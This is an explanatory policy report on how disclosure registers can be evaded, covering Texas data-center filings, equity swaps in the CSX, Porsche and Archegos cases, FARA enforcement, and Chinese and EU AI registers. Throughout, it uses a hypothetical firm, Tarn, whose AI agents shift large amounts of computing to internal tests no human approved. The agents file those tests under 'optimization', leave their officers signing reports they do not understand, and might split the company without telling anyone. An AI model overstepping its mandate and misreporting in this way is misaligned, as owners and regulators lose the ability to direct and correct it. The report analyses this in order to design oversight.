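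Senate Bill 6 discourages speculative and duplicate requests through fees, security payments and a question about similar requests. But the question covers only Texas, so a developer doesn't have to disclose a duplicate request in Oklahoma. *Texas approves plan to review first batch of data centers* (Webb, 2026) reports that the commission also reduced the nonrefundable fees in June, which makes speculative requests cheaper. An official looking for one unexplained data center among these requests would spend most of their time on projects that will never be built.

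The customer named in a connection filing is often a landlord. A developer may request 200 megawatts, build the data halls and lease them to companies that install their own computers. The law requires the developer to prove that it controls the land, but not to disclose who will use the computers. The utility can therefore meter the electricity accurately and be paid for it without knowing which company used it.

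A site may also switch to AI computing without a new connection. Bitcoin mines already have large power supplies, cooling and security, and some owners have replaced the mining machines with AI chips. Core Scientific, a mining company, has been converting a site in Denton, Texas, for the AI cloud company CoreWeave. The Texas filing duty applies to new or expanded connections, so a conversion within the existing power supply may not trigger it. The annual EIA survey would be more likely to record the change.

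### Adding a tenant, a purpose and a name

Even a complete register of power connections would show a site's capacity and growth but not who decided what to run there. Three extra questions would bring the filing closer to showing how people direct the work. EIA's figures of 1,400 filers and $94.94 an hour allow a rough estimate of the cost, but the hours in this table are guesses.

| Added question | Hours per filer | Yearly cost for all filers | A true answer from Tarn in month 18 |
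|---|---|---|---|
| Which tenants use more than 1 megawatt? | 1 | $133,000 | None; Tarn uses the whole site |
| How much power goes to customers' work, and how much to the company's own? | 4 | $532,000 | 40 megawatts on internal tests |
| Which human approved that division, and when? | 1 | $133,000 | Nobody |

Together they would cost about $800,000 a year, or roughly $570 per filer. The greater harm to companies would be commercial, since competitors could learn a great deal from a list of tenants or a sudden increase in internal work. Developers who won't let ERCOT publish their water use would strongly oppose releasing this information, so the answers would probably have to stay confidential.

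The tenant question would not help with Tarn, but officials could use it to learn whom to ask at a leased site. The question about purpose is more useful but harder to design well. Tarn's agents would put the tests under "optimization" again if the form had that category, so the form should offer only two: customers' work and the company's own. An inspector could then compare the figure for customers' work with customer invoices. If Tarn claimed that all 80 megawatts served customers while it was turning customers away, the invoices should raise doubts.

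The name is the hardest of the three answers to supply without a human noticing, as long as the regulator contacts the named person directly and not through an email address that the agents read. A confirming phone call would take a few minutes, and officials could call only the sites where the division of power had changed by more than a tenth since the previous year.

EIA's form would be a poor place for these questions if officials wanted to act on the answers. EIA plans to collect the data under a confidentiality law that restricts individual responses to statistical use, so it could publish a national total for internal computing but couldn't warn anyone about Tarn. A state could instead put the questions in the customer's connection agreement and require new answers every year. ERCOT has already asked developers more than 250 questions, so three more would add little work. If the questions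 had reached Tarn's owner in the ninth month, the owner would have had to find out who had approved using a quarter of the site for tests. At that point, 20 megawatts of customers' work could still have been saved before the tests doubled.

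## Can a reporting threshold survive filers who restructure? Swaps and hidden share stakes

Dividing a data center between two sites can keep it below the Texas power threshold. Investors in listed companies can stay below a disclosure threshold by signing a swap contract with a bank, which gives them nearly everything that comes with owning shares without making them the owners. Courts and regulators have argued since at least 2008 over whether such contracts should count toward the threshold.

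### The 5 percent rule and the swap

Congress passed the Williams Act in 1968, when more bidders were taking over companies by offering to buy shares directly from shareholders, who had to decide whether to sell while knowing little about the bidder. Under the act, anyone who becomes the beneficial owner of more than 5 percent of a listed company's voting shares must tell the company and the SEC. The filing, Schedule 13D, gives the holder's identity, the source of the money and the purpose of the purchase. Investors who do not seek to influence control may use a shorter form, Schedule 13G. Bracewell's *SEC Modernizes Beneficial Ownership Reporting* explains that the SEC shortened the deadline for a Schedule 13D from ten days to five business days.

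Here, a "beneficial owner" is any person or company with the power to vote or sell the shares, or to direct someone else to do so. The term has a different meaning on an ownership register.

*CSX Corp. v. The Children's Inv. Fund Mgmt* (2011), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit, describes how a cash-settled total-return swap gets around this definition. The investor pays a bank interest on an agreed sum, as if it had borrowed the price of the shares. The bank pays the investor any dividends and any rise in the share price, and the investor pays the bank for any fall. At the end they settle in cash, and no shares pass between them. The bank usually buys the same number of shares as a hedge, so that its gains on them cover what it owes.

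Suppose a company has 100 million shares at $50 each. An investor buys 4 million of them and enters swaps on 10 million more, divided equally among four banks. Six months later the price is $60.

- The investor's own shares have gained $40 million.
- The banks owe it $100 million on the swaps.
- At 5 percent a year, it owes them $12.5 million in interest on $500 million.

It has made $127.5 million, almost as much as if it had owned 14 percent of the company. But it can vote only 4 percent of the shares, and each bank holds 2.5 percent, so nobody files under the 5 percent rule.

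The investor has no right to the banks' votes. But *Decision in CSX on Derivatives and Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2008) points out that a bank may still want to please the investor, since future swap business could depend on how the bank votes. When the swaps end, the banks no longer need their 10 million shares, and the investor is an obvious buyer.

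### CSX: avoiding a threshold or evading it

Two hedge funds, The Children's Investment Fund (TCI) and 3G Capital, used such swaps on CSX, an American railroad whose policies they wanted to change. TCI spread its swaps among several banks so that no bank's hedge would exceed 5 percent. 3G's shares and swaps together never exceeded 5 percent, so it needed only one bank. By 10 April 2007 the funds together owned more than 5 percent of CSX outright, but they did not file as a group until 19 December. They proposed their own directors three weeks later and eventually won four board seats.

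CSX sued in March 2008. The trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, thought that looking only at the parties' legal rights "exalts form over substance", according to Ropes & Gray's *CSX Decision Results in Beneficial Ownership but No Meaningful Relief* (2008). But he left open whether TCI was an ordinary beneficial owner of the banks' CSX shares. He relied on an anti-evasion rule, which treats investors as owners if they use an arrangement to avoid ownership as part of a "plan or scheme to evade" the filing. He found overwhelming evidence that evasion was TCI's purpose. He also found that the funds had bought 6.4 percent of CSX after forming a group. He prohibited future violations but concluded that he could not stop the funds from voting those shares.

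The appeals judges disagreed about swaps. Almost three years after hearing the case, they left that question undecided and sent the case back for findings on whether the funds had formed a group to buy shares. They also lifted the order against future violations. They confirmed that the funds could vote because shareholders had the information for six months before the meeting.

One of them, Judge Ralph Winter, argued that swaps should not count without an agreement about the banks' votes or shares. He wrote that investors gain little from long, expensive lawsuits about someone's state of mind, and that under a clear rule the market at least knows what isn't disclosed. He also thought swaps were a poor way to gain control, because TCI had to end them and then buy shares at the market price. The example above suggests otherwise, because an investor that ends its swaps at $60 pays $60 for each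 share but has received $10 per share from the bank, so apart from interest it gets the shares at the old price.

A different rule had already partly exposed TCI. TCI had made an antitrust filing about its plan to buy more than $500 million of CSX stock, and CSX mentioned both the filing and TCI's derivatives in a quarterly report on 18 April 2007. An arrangement that keeps an investor below one threshold may not keep it below another that measures something else.

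### Porsche and Archegos

German law had a similar gap in 2008. Holders had to report options that would deliver shares, but not options that paid out in cash. On Sunday 26 October, Porsche announced that it held 42.6 percent of Volkswagen's ordinary shares and cash-settled options on another 31.5 percent. The state of Lower Saxony held about 20 percent, which left roughly 6 percent for everyone else. Short sellers, who had sold borrowed Volkswagen shares, needed to buy back about twice that. The share price rose from around €210 on Friday to more than €1,000 on Tuesday, briefly making Volkswagen the most valuable listed company in the world. A German court acquitted Porsche's former chief executive and finance chief of market manipulation in 2016.

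American prosecutors said that by March 2021 Archegos Capital Management, the family office of the investor Bill Hwang, had about $36 billion of its own capital and more than $160 billion of positions, mostly through swaps. At that ratio, a 22.5 percent fall in the value of its positions would wipe out its capital. Its exposure to the media company ViacomCBS was equivalent to more than half of the freely traded shares, though it was not seeking control of any company. When ViacomCBS's price dropped that month, Archegos couldn't pay what it owed, and its banks rushed to sell the shares they held as hedges. Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion, Nomura about $2.9 billion, and Morgan Stanley and UBS somewhat under $1 billion each.

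Each bank knew about its own swaps with Archegos but had to ask Archegos about its swaps with other banks, and Archegos lied. A jury convicted Hwang of fraud in 2024. Regulators knew little more than the banks. As a family office, Archegos was exempt from the confidential reports that hedge fund advisers file. American rules did not require banks to report swaps on single stocks to a central data repository until November 2021, eight months after Archegos collapsed. Banks that booked some of the trades in Europe already had to report them there, but no authority combined the available records in time.

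Better reporting would probably have helped in all three cases, but different people needed it. CSX's other shareholders wanted to know who was seeking influence, Volkswagen's short sellers needed to know how few shares were available, and Archegos's banks needed to know how large its positions were in total.

### Rules that count economic exposure

Britain has counted such contracts since 2009. An investor in a British company must generally report when the shares it owns plus the shares behind its derivatives reach 3 percent. The European Union has had a similar rule since 2015, with a first threshold of 5 percent that member states may lower.

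These rules convert a contract into shares using its delta, the change in the contract's value when the share price moves by one unit. A plain swap has a delta of 1, so a swap on 10 percent of a company counts as 10 percent. An option's value changes less than the share price, so an option on 10 percent with a delta of 0.3 counts as 3 percent. If the share price rises and the delta reaches 0.6, the same option counts as 6 percent, and its holder may have to file without having traded. Investors with many options must therefore recalculate constantly.

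The SEC proposed two changes of its own. Rule 10B-1, proposed in December 2021, would have required public reports of large swap positions, along with any holdings in the underlying shares and related instruments, according to AIMA, a trade association for hedge funds. The other proposal would have treated holders of cash-settled derivatives not covered by Rule 10B-1 as owners of the underlying shares, unless they were passive investors. McDermott's *Final SEC Rules Amending Schedule 13G and 13D Beneficial Ownership Reporting* says the SEC dropped that second proposal in 2023 and issued guidance that mostly repeated the existing definitions. Pillsbury's *SEC Rule Changes Shareholder Ownership Reporting* lists the circumstances in which a holder would count as an owner, including having voting power over the shares or a plan to evade reporting.

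Rule 10B-1 lasted longer. The SEC reopened it for comment in June 2023 but withdrew it two years later, along with 13 other proposals, in *Withdrawal of Proposed Regulatory Actions* (2025). The only reason the agency gave was that it no longer intended to finish them.

The investor with 4 percent in shares and 10 percent in swaps would be treated as follows:

| Test | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
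| US 5 percent rule | Shares the investor can vote or sell | 4 percent, no filing |
| Kaplan's reading in CSX | Also the banks' hedges, if the swaps were part of a plan to evade | Up to 14 percent, depending on intent |
| British and EU rules | Shares and swaps together | 14 percent, filing required |
| Proposed Rule 10B-1 | Swaps above 5 percent of the shares, with related holdings | Filing required, showing both positions |

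### Guidance and penalties in 2026

On 9 July 2026, SEC staff answered the question the appeals court had avoided. Mondaq's *SEC Issues New CFIs On Beneficial Ownership Reporting For Total Return Swaps* explains that a standard cash-settled swap alone is neither ownership nor evidence of evasion. An investor may count as an owner if it uses the swap to direct the bank's votes or arrange in advance to acquire the shares. Recklessness about creating a false appearance may be enough, even if the investor did not intend to deceive anyone. National Law Review's *SEC Staff Issues Helpful CFIs Clarifying Beneficial Ownership Implications* (2026) stresses that these exceptions are narrow. TCI would probably have a good defence under the staff's guidance, since spreading swaps among banks to stay below 5 percent is not an arrangement about votes or future purchases.

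The same guidance was stricter about the people behind a filer. Herbst-Bayliss (2026) reported in *US activist investors must disclose clients in filings, SEC says* that activist investors would have to identify their clients. The duty covers an entity formed to raise money for a campaign at one named company, if its investors knew the target beforehand. A general fund that later chose the same target would not fit that description.

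In October the SEC also showed how hard it can be for investors to tell when their separate holdings will be counted together. It had investigated members of Climate Action 100+, an investor coalition, over the 2021 election of new directors at ExxonMobil. According to Legal 500's *SEC Issues Section 21(a) Report On Investor Coalitions* (2026), the SEC brought no case but said that coordinated voting through an intermediary could imply an agreement, even between members who denied having one. Mayer Brown's *SEC Investigative Report Addresses Possible Schedule 13D Reporting Obligations* (2026) adds that bad publicity for members who vote differently may be part of the evidence.

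Other changes point towards less reporting. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Proposes Narrowing Hedge Fund Reporting Requirements* (2026) describes a plan to raise the threshold for advisers' confidential reports from $150 million in private fund assets to $1 billion. None of the SEC agenda items that Cleary Gottlieb (2026) highlights would revive Rule 10B-1.

Some filers don't need to restructure because they can simply file late. Elon Musk reported his Twitter stake 11 days late in 2022 and allegedly saved $150 million by buying more shares before the price rose. Ben-Ami, Glusband and Davis report in *Schedule 13D and 13G* that a trust in his name settled in 2026 for $1.5 million. The penalty was the largest of its kind and came to 1 percent of the alleged savings.

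### The case for leaving the gap open

Opponents of wider disclosure say it reduces the profits of investors who find out what is wrong with a company. Brav, Jiang, Partnoy and Thomas (2008) found that share prices rose by roughly 7 percent around the disclosure of an activist hedge fund's stake. In the $5 billion company above, an investor with 5 percent would gain $17.5 million from a 7 percent rise, and one exposed to 14 percent would gain $49 million. If the research and campaign cost $20 million, only the second investor has a reason to start.

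Early disclosure also warns managers. The appeals court in the CSX case quoted a textbook's prediction that they would "begin defensive efforts in earnest". Those efforts make a badly run company more likely to stay that way.

The activist's extra profit comes partly from people who sell at the old price without knowing a campaign is coming. This profit is easier to defend if the campaign makes the company more valuable, but the evidence for that is mixed. Brav and co-authors found no reversal of the gains over the following year, but deHaan, Larcker and McClure (2019) found little long-run benefit once they weighted companies by size. Neither study tests whether counting swaps reduces the number of campaigns. Comparing Britain before and after 2009 might have tested this if the financial crisis had not disrupted markets at the same time. This defense also doesn't apply to Archegos, whose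 swaps financed no campaign.

### What would count as exposure to an AI system?

Filers can avoid a threshold based on legal form by adopting another form with the same substance. Suppose Congress required a report from every company whose AI systems approve more than half of its payments and contracts. Tarn could avoid reporting by having its two officers click "approve" on all 10,000 items a month, which would cut the AI share from 96 percent to zero on paper. The officers would resemble the banks in the CSX case, which held the votes but had reasons to go along with the client.

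The nearest equivalent of economic exposure would be how much the company's actions change when its AI systems recommend something different. Planted errors can measure this, because each one is a changed recommendation. If the officers catch 5 of 50, the other 45 go through, and the agents' delta is 0.9. Tarn would then count as having about 9,000 AI approvals a month, despite the officers' clicks. If the officers caught 45, the count would be about 1,000.

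This measure covers only what the agents propose, so it misses alternatives they never put forward. A lender whose staff nearly always follow a credit-scoring program would also score high. A regulator could exempt software that applies fixed rules written by a person, much as SEC staff cleared the standard swap, but some companies would then describe their agents as software of that kind.

Securities law has two more ideas worth borrowing. Under SEC staff interpretations, an investor who gives an adviser all power over its shares must still report them if it can take that power back within 60 days. The investor and the adviser may therefore both count as owners, whereas Tarn's ownership filing has room only for the party that can take the power back. The staff also disregard a cap on converting securities into shares unless it is binding and the parties cannot waive it. By the same reasoning,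 a requirement for human approval should count only if neither the officers nor the agents can switch it off.

Tarn could also divide itself into ten companies with 1,000 approvals each. Regulators could fairly easily count these together if the companies shared an owner, a bank account or a set of instructions. Similar behaviour alone would not show coordination, because unrelated companies that rent the same AI model may make the same choices without agreeing to.

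The American anti-evasion rule would be the hardest part to transfer, because it applies only when someone planned to evade reporting or was at least reckless. Tarn's agents might split the company into ten small firms to reduce paperwork, without telling anyone. Congress would have to require a filing whenever the firms' combined total passed the threshold, whether or not any human had meant to stay below it.

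## What happens when a disclosure law is rarely enforced? The Foreign Agents Registration Act

Like the anti-evasion rule in securities law, the criminal penalties of the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) depend on intent. Since 1938, FARA has required people who do political work in the United States for foreign interests to disclose the relationship in a public record.

Congress passed the law after a House committee investigated Nazi propaganda. The committee's former chair, John McCormack, gave the example of Ivy Lee, who ran one of the country's largest public relations firms. A Swiss company controlled by the German dye industry employed the firm. Lee admitted knowing that his reports went to members of the German government. The Act required people like Lee to disclose such work but did not ban it.

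### Who must register

The Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA)* (2026) sets out the current terms. A "foreign principal" is a foreign government or political party, an organization based abroad, or almost any person outside the United States. An agent is anyone who acts at a foreign principal's order or request, or under its direction or control, and does one of four things for it in the United States:

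- tries to influence American policy or public opinion;
- works as its publicist or political consultant;
- collects or hands out money;
- represents it before the federal government.

An agent has ten days to register with the Justice Department. The registration, made under oath, names every foreign principal, includes the contracts, and reports the money received and spent. The agent must update it every six months, label anything it circulates for the principal, and file a copy within 48 hours.

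The Act has eight exemptions, which cover diplomats, lawyers in court and some commercial, religious and academic work, among others. The most disputed is for lobbyists. Since 1995, people who lobby for a foreign company or individual have been able to register under the Lobbying Disclosure Act instead, provided the work is not for a foreign government or political party. Those who do so disclose less about their money and activities, and the congressional offices that run the register do not inspect anyone. When a government controls a company, it may also be hard to tell which of them the lobbying is for.

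People who use a FARA exemption don't have to tell the Justice Department, so its database has no record of them. Mondaq's *Congressional Spotlight On FARA* reports that the Senate passed a bill in late 2025 that would require lobbyists to disclose when they rely on their exemption.

Willful violations carry up to five years in prison. A violation is willful only if the violator knew that the law specifically prohibited the conduct, according to *The Foreign Agents Registration Act* (2026), an annual review by the law firm Saul Ewing.

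### The 2016 audit

At a House committee's request, the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General reviewed how the department enforced the Act and published *Audit of the National Security Division’s Enforcement and Administration* (2016). The auditors interviewed officials, prosecutors and FBI agents, and examined filings from 2013 to 2015 by 78 registrants, about 22 percent of the total. They picked files that looked risky, such as those with large payments or apparent discrepancies, and did not intend the results to describe all registrants.

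| What they checked | Late or deficient | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| New registrations | 8 of 13 | 7 to 343 days late |
| Registrants' six-monthly statements | 39 of 78 had at least one late | 8 had filed none since January 2013 |
| New contracts of existing registrants | 49 of 86 | 57 days late on average |
| Dated publicity material | 278 of 457 items | Missed the 48-hour limit |
| Labels on publicity material | 234 of 498 items | No label |

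The last two rows leave out one registrant who sent in 780 items, mostly in monthly batches.

The audit's summary reports that 62 percent of initial registrations were late, but that figure is based on only 13 files. The 50 percent figure for six-monthly statements is slightly too low because it includes five registrants, out of 78, who did not have to file any. Of the 73 who had to file, 53 percent were late at least once. The contracts are the strongest evidence, because these registrants had been through the process before and still missed the deadline by nearly two months on average.

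Eight people ran the register, including two staff lawyers, one of whom had left by the end of the audit. They handled filings from 360 registrants, and the office completed 87 inspections of them from 2008 to 2014, about 12 a year. The staff also looked for people who should have registered, mainly by reading publications, websites and lobbying filings. In ten years the office sent about 130 letters of inquiry, and 38 recipients registered as a result. It could not compel anyone to hand over documents, though the department had asked Congress for that power in 1991 and 1999.

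Between 1966 and 2015 the department brought seven criminal cases under the Act. One ended in a conviction at trial, two in guilty pleas to FARA charges, and two in guilty pleas to other charges. The remaining two failed, one because of a time limit and the other after the lead prosecutor resigned. The department had not sought a civil injunction since 1991.

Officials disagreed about what the law was for. Many FBI agents considered prosecution a good way to deter covert influence and to pressure suspects into cooperating. They complained that the National Security Division, which had to approve charges, was slow and reluctant. The division replied that the main goal was to get people to register, and that it approved charges when it could prove a willful violation. Unlike the division, the FBI also counted cases under Section 951, a separate law against acting for a foreign government without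 notifying the Attorney General, which the division called "espionage lite". The division kept no record of how many FARA cases it had turned down, so the auditors could not test the FBI's complaint.

### More prosecutions, and some defeats

In August 2016, journalists reported that Paul Manafort, then Donald Trump's campaign chairman, had been involved in undisclosed lobbying for Ukrainian interests. Special Counsel Robert Mueller charged him in 2017, and he pleaded guilty the next year to a conspiracy that included FARA violations. In *Deputy Assistant Attorney General National Security Division Adam Hickey Delivers Remarks*, Hickey credits Mueller's office with helping to reverse a 60 percent fall in active registrations since the late 1980s.

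In 2024, prosecutors brought new charges under the Act against three people: Sue Mi Terry, a former CIA analyst; Linda Sun, a former aide to two New York governors; and David Rivera, a former congressman. That was nearly half the number of cases brought in the 50 years before 2016. The growth in registrations is harder to measure. According to PolicyRisk's summary of an April 2026 notice, the Justice Department expected about 700 respondents a year to use its form for amending a registration. That is almost twice the 360 active registrants in 2014, but it is a planning estimate for one form, not a count of agents.

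The government also failed to win some cases. In 2019 a jury acquitted Gregory Craig, a former White House counsel accused of misleading the FARA office. In 2022 another jury acquitted Thomas Barrack, a Trump fundraiser charged under Section 951. Sun's jury deadlocked in December 2025. Sometimes the department did not enforce its own demands. It told AJ+, an American affiliate of Al Jazeera, to register within 30 days. According to Mondaq's *FARA Enforcement Update*, 1,879 days later AJ+ had not registered and the department had not sued.

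The Justice Department's most consequential defeat was in a civil case against the casino owner Steve Wynn. It alleged that he had lobbied Trump at the request of Chinese officials until October 2017. After a long correspondence, it sued in 2022 to make him register. *DC District Court Holds DOJ Cannot Compel Retroactive FARA Registration*, by Rosenwald, Jeffress and Hussain, describes this as the department's first such suit in over 30 years. The district court dismissed the case because any agency relationship had ended. The D.C. Circuit (2024) agreed that June, following its own 1987 decision that the duty to file expires when the agent stops acting.

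King & Spalding's *Attorney General of the United States v. Wynn* (2024) points out that criminal prosecution is the only remaining option against a former agent. Prosecutors have five years from the agent's last act to bring charges. For Wynn, that period ran out in October 2022, the same month the district court dismissed the civil suit. The ruling doesn't bind courts in other circuits, and some members of Congress have proposed making registration retroactive.

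### The 2025 instruction and the position in 2026

On 5 February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to limit criminal charges under FARA and Section 951 to conduct "similar to more traditional espionage by foreign government actors". Mayer Brown's *FARA Enforcement In 2025* (2026) reports that she also disbanded an FBI task force whose work had led to some of the earlier investigations. King & Spalding's *Trump's DOJ Rolls Back Enforcement of the Foreign Agents Registration Act* (2025) notes that, read literally, the instruction may rule out charges over operations that feed information into the United States, which were what Congress had in mind when it passed FARA in 1938.

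Prosecutors cited the instruction when they dropped foreign-agent charges against Representative Henry Cuellar. Trump later pardoned him on the remaining bribery charges. Prosecutors continued most other pending foreign-agent cases but began no significant new ones in 2025.

The signals in 2026 were mixed. In May a Miami jury convicted Rivera and an associate, Esther Nuhfer, of secretly lobbying for Venezuela's government in connection with a $50 million contract. That month the mayor of Arcadia, California, pleaded guilty under Section 951 to working for China. Mondaq's *FARA's Future* reports that in August the department was considering a rule to expand exemptions used by companies and law firms, and that in September it publicly warned unregistered agents about prosecution. Sun's retrial is due in January 2027. *Companies Can Prepare For Likely Changes To FARA Regime* (Bowman and Ginsburg,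 2026) reported in late November that companies were still wondering whether the decade of heightened criminal enforcement was over.

### Too little enforcement, or too broad a law?

Transparency campaigners blame the poor record on weak enforcement, and the Sunlight Foundation's *Report finds delays and delinquencies in foreign lobbying disclosure* (2016) took the audit as evidence that enforcement should be firmer. Federal auditors had already found late filings in 1974 and 1990, and unregistered agents in 1980. Agents have little reason to file on time if they see that late filers face no consequences.

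This explains late filing better than the fall in registrations. Active registrations peaked at 916 in 1987, when prosecutions were already very rare. They dropped sharply only after Congress introduced a filing fee in 1993 and the lobbying exemption in 1995, which released many people from the duty to register. Registrations by firms and other organizations also held steady or rose in 2025, according to Saul Ewing, although the department had just announced that it would bring fewer criminal cases. Lawyers may have told clients that a later administration could still charge them within the five-year limit.

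Civil-liberties groups and nonprofits see the breadth of the law as the deeper problem. Its definitions cover acting on a "request" from almost anyone abroad. Read literally, they could require an American charity to register as a foreign agent for organizing a petition that a partner in Kenya suggested. No government could prosecute everyone who fits these definitions, so officials have to choose whom to prosecute, and they may choose people they dislike. In 1951 the government prosecuted the writer W.E.B. Du Bois for failing to register a group he had chaired that campaigned against nuclear weapons, but the judge acquitted him.

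These critics have had more to worry about since September 2025, when Trump directed terrorism task forces to pursue FARA charges against nongovernmental organizations and others suspected of supporting political violence. The Justice Department's warning a year later mentioned demonstrations that advance a foreign power's goals, though the department also promised not to inhibit free speech or be influenced by anyone's politics, as quoted in The Ritz Herald's *Justice Department Warns of Prison Risk for Unregistered Foreign Agents*. As of May 2026, Saul Ewing knew of no prosecutions under the 2025 directive. The recent convictions of Rivera and Nuhfer fit the critics' account less well, since the two were secretly working for a foreign government on a very large contract.

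Both explanations can be right. A law that covers far more people than anyone intends to prosecute will have many violators, and people who see others ignore it without punishment may ignore it too.

The registration figures cover only people who filed, so they can't show how much each explanation contributes. An increase could mean that more agents obeyed the law, that foreign governments hired more of them, or that nervous lawyers registered clients who were exempt. The 38 registrations from 130 letters don't give a rate of non-compliance either, because staff wrote only to people they already suspected. Investigators could get a better estimate by taking a random sample of lobbyists with foreign clients and checking how many had wrongly relied on the exemption, though the sample would miss anyone who had not registered at all.

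### What this means for AI-run organizations

People with the most to hide have the strongest reason not to file. FBI agents told the auditors that the American agent was often the one who wanted to avoid registering, since the agent would lose credibility if audiences knew who was behind the message. A consultancy that charges for human judgment would have a similar reason not to report that AI agents write its advice. As with ownership registers, a company's absence from a register of AI-run organizations would be poor evidence that humans direct it.

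Unregistered companies would also be harder to find than unregistered lobbyists. Lobbyists have to approach people, who can later tell others about it. Marco Rubio, whom Rivera had lobbied when Rubio was a senator, testified at the trial. Tarn's agents moved half the site to other work without having to persuade anybody, so a journalist or an official searching the internet would probably have found nothing. The best leads would have been customers whom Tarn turned away and records held by its suppliers. A regulator would need the power to demand those records before it could prove a violation, and the FARA office lacked that power. The auditors thought it would be useful, but wanted strict controls because officials could abuse it.

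The willfulness requirement would be a greater obstacle. Suppose the law required a company to report within 30 days whenever its AI systems had used at least a quarter of its computing for a purpose no human had approved. Tarn would have reached that threshold in the ninth month. Its agents' logs contained the relevant facts, but software can't be imprisoned. The officers believed the reports they signed, and the owner read only the first page. A prosecutor would have to prove that one of these people knew about the duty and chose not to file, and none of them did. American courts have sometimes combined what several employees knew and treated the total as the company's knowledge, but that would help a prosecutor little here because Tarn's two officers knew almost nothing. If the law punishes only people who know about a violation, an owner may reduce the risk of punishment by not asking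 what the AI systems are doing.

The Act makes officers and directors responsible for ensuring that their organization registers. A law on AI-run companies could do the same, add a modest fine for any missing filing regardless of fault, and reserve prison for deliberate lies. The FARA office twice asked for civil fines in the 1990s and did not get them. Its staff later worried that fining people for lateness would discourage them from disclosing anything. Waiving the fine for companies that find and correct their own omissions would reduce that risk.

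Legislators would also have to avoid the result in Wynn's case. If the duty to report ended when the unapproved work did, Tarn's owner could discover the tests, stop them the same afternoon and have no duty to report them. Drift may often end soon after a human learns of it, so the duty would end just as someone became able to report. A law could instead require a report on each past quarter, just as a tax return covers last year's income even if the job has ended.

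## What registers of algorithms and AI systems record in China and the European Union

China and the European Union register AI systems, whereas the Foreign Agents Registration Act registers people and firms. An entry may concern a news feed, a chatbot or hiring software. China wanted to control what its public sees online, and the EU wanted to protect health, safety and basic rights. Neither aimed to find organizations that humans no longer direct. A company that uses forty AI systems might be linked to forty entries or none, and nobody has to file an entry about the company as a whole.

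### How a service gets onto the Chinese registers

China's internet regulator began with rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022. They cover software that ranks, selects or dispatches, including the systems that assign orders to food couriers. Interim rules on generative AI followed in August 2023. A company goes through roughly these steps:

1. It decides whether its service could influence public opinion or mobilize people, because only such services have to file. The generative AI rules also leave out systems that a company uses internally and does not offer to the public.
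2. For a recommendation algorithm, it files with the national regulator within ten working days of launch. It has to report later changes to the filed details just as quickly.
3. For a generative AI service, it makes a separate filing that starts at the regulator's provincial office. A product with both kinds of software needs both filings, a requirement that Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call "dual filing".
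4. If its product only calls on a model that somebody has already filed, it registers the product with the local office instead.
5. It displays the model's name and its filing or registration number prominently in the product or on the product's information page.

China's generative AI lists have grown quickly. The latest figures come from the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), and earlier figures come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026).

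| | End of 2025 | End of August 2026 | End of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI services filed | 748 | 1,112 | 1,245 |
| Applications registered that use a filed model | 435 | 731 | 955 |

One of the 133 services added in September and October imitates human interaction, a type of service that has had its own rules since July. ABC Color points out that the totals do not equal the number of models or companies, since one company can file several services.

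### What the entries contain

The public part of an algorithm filing is short. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, examined the first thirty entries, from companies such as Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, and found that most were a single page with six brief answers. The social network Weibo gave an explanation of its "hot search" list that anyone could have guessed: it adds up how much people search for, discuss and spread a topic, then multiplies the total by a rate of interaction.

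The regulator receives more information than it publishes. Sheehan and Du used screenshots in the registry's user manual to work out what companies must submit. A company must name every data set it used for training and the source of each, disclose whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information, and upload its own assessment of the algorithm's security. It does not appear to hand over the code. Officials may struggle to understand what they receive. In one reported meeting, ByteDance's staff had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms.

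Experts disagree about whether filing is only a notification or works as a licence. In ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Angela Huyue Zhang relays lawyers' observation that many firms only have to register their security assessments with a local office, while Matt Sheehan thinks regulators came to treat registration more like licensing. The time filing takes supports Sheehan's view. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports Beijing's average as an achievement, but a simple notification would hardly need that long. If officials can hold up a launch, companies have a strong reason to file and to answer questions.

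None of the known fields covers who can overrule the software. An entry for a courier company's dispatch system could show that an algorithm assigns the orders, but not whether any manager still looks at the delivery times it sets. A draft on research ethics from August 2025 came closer, since it would require outside experts to review research on highly autonomous decision-making systems, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. But the review would cover research projects, not the companies that later use such systems. Tarn would have filed nothing in China, because its agents buy computing and sign contracts but offer the public nothing to read.

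### The European database

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires the European Commission to set up and maintain a database of "high-risk" AI systems. The high-risk uses listed in the Act include hiring and managing workers, marking exams, scoring borrowers, deciding on public benefits, policing and border control. Large general-purpose models are covered by a notification duty separate from this database.

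Providers, who develop a system and sell it or put it into use under their own name, do most of the registration work. Deployers, the organizations that use the system, register only if they are public bodies or act for one.

| Who registers | Main contents of the entry |
|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | Contact details, intended purpose, the data it uses and how it works, whether it is still on the market, countries, any certificate, instructions for use |
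| Provider that judges its own listed system not to be high-risk | Contact details, intended purpose, the exemption it relies on, whether the system is still on the market |
| Public body that uses a high-risk system | Contact details, a link to the provider's entry, summaries of its assessments of the effects on basic rights and data protection |

Entries on policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. These entries are also shorter, because the provider leaves out the description of the data and the system's logic, and a police force leaves out the summaries of its assessments. The public therefore learns nothing from the database about some of the state's most coercive uses of AI, and officials with access learn less than they would about a hiring tool.

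Luna, the AI agent at Andon Market, interviewed applicants and planned shifts. If the shop were in Stockholm, like Andon Labs' café, Andon Labs would probably have to register Luna once the registration rules apply, because it both built and deployed the agent. A shopkeeper who bought a similar agent from another company would not have to register anything.

### Providers that exempt themselves

A provider may decide that a system on the Act's list is not high-risk if the system poses no significant risk and does only limited work, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for a decision that somebody else makes. Software that looks for patterns in past human decisions can also qualify, as long as it does not replace or influence those decisions without proper human review.

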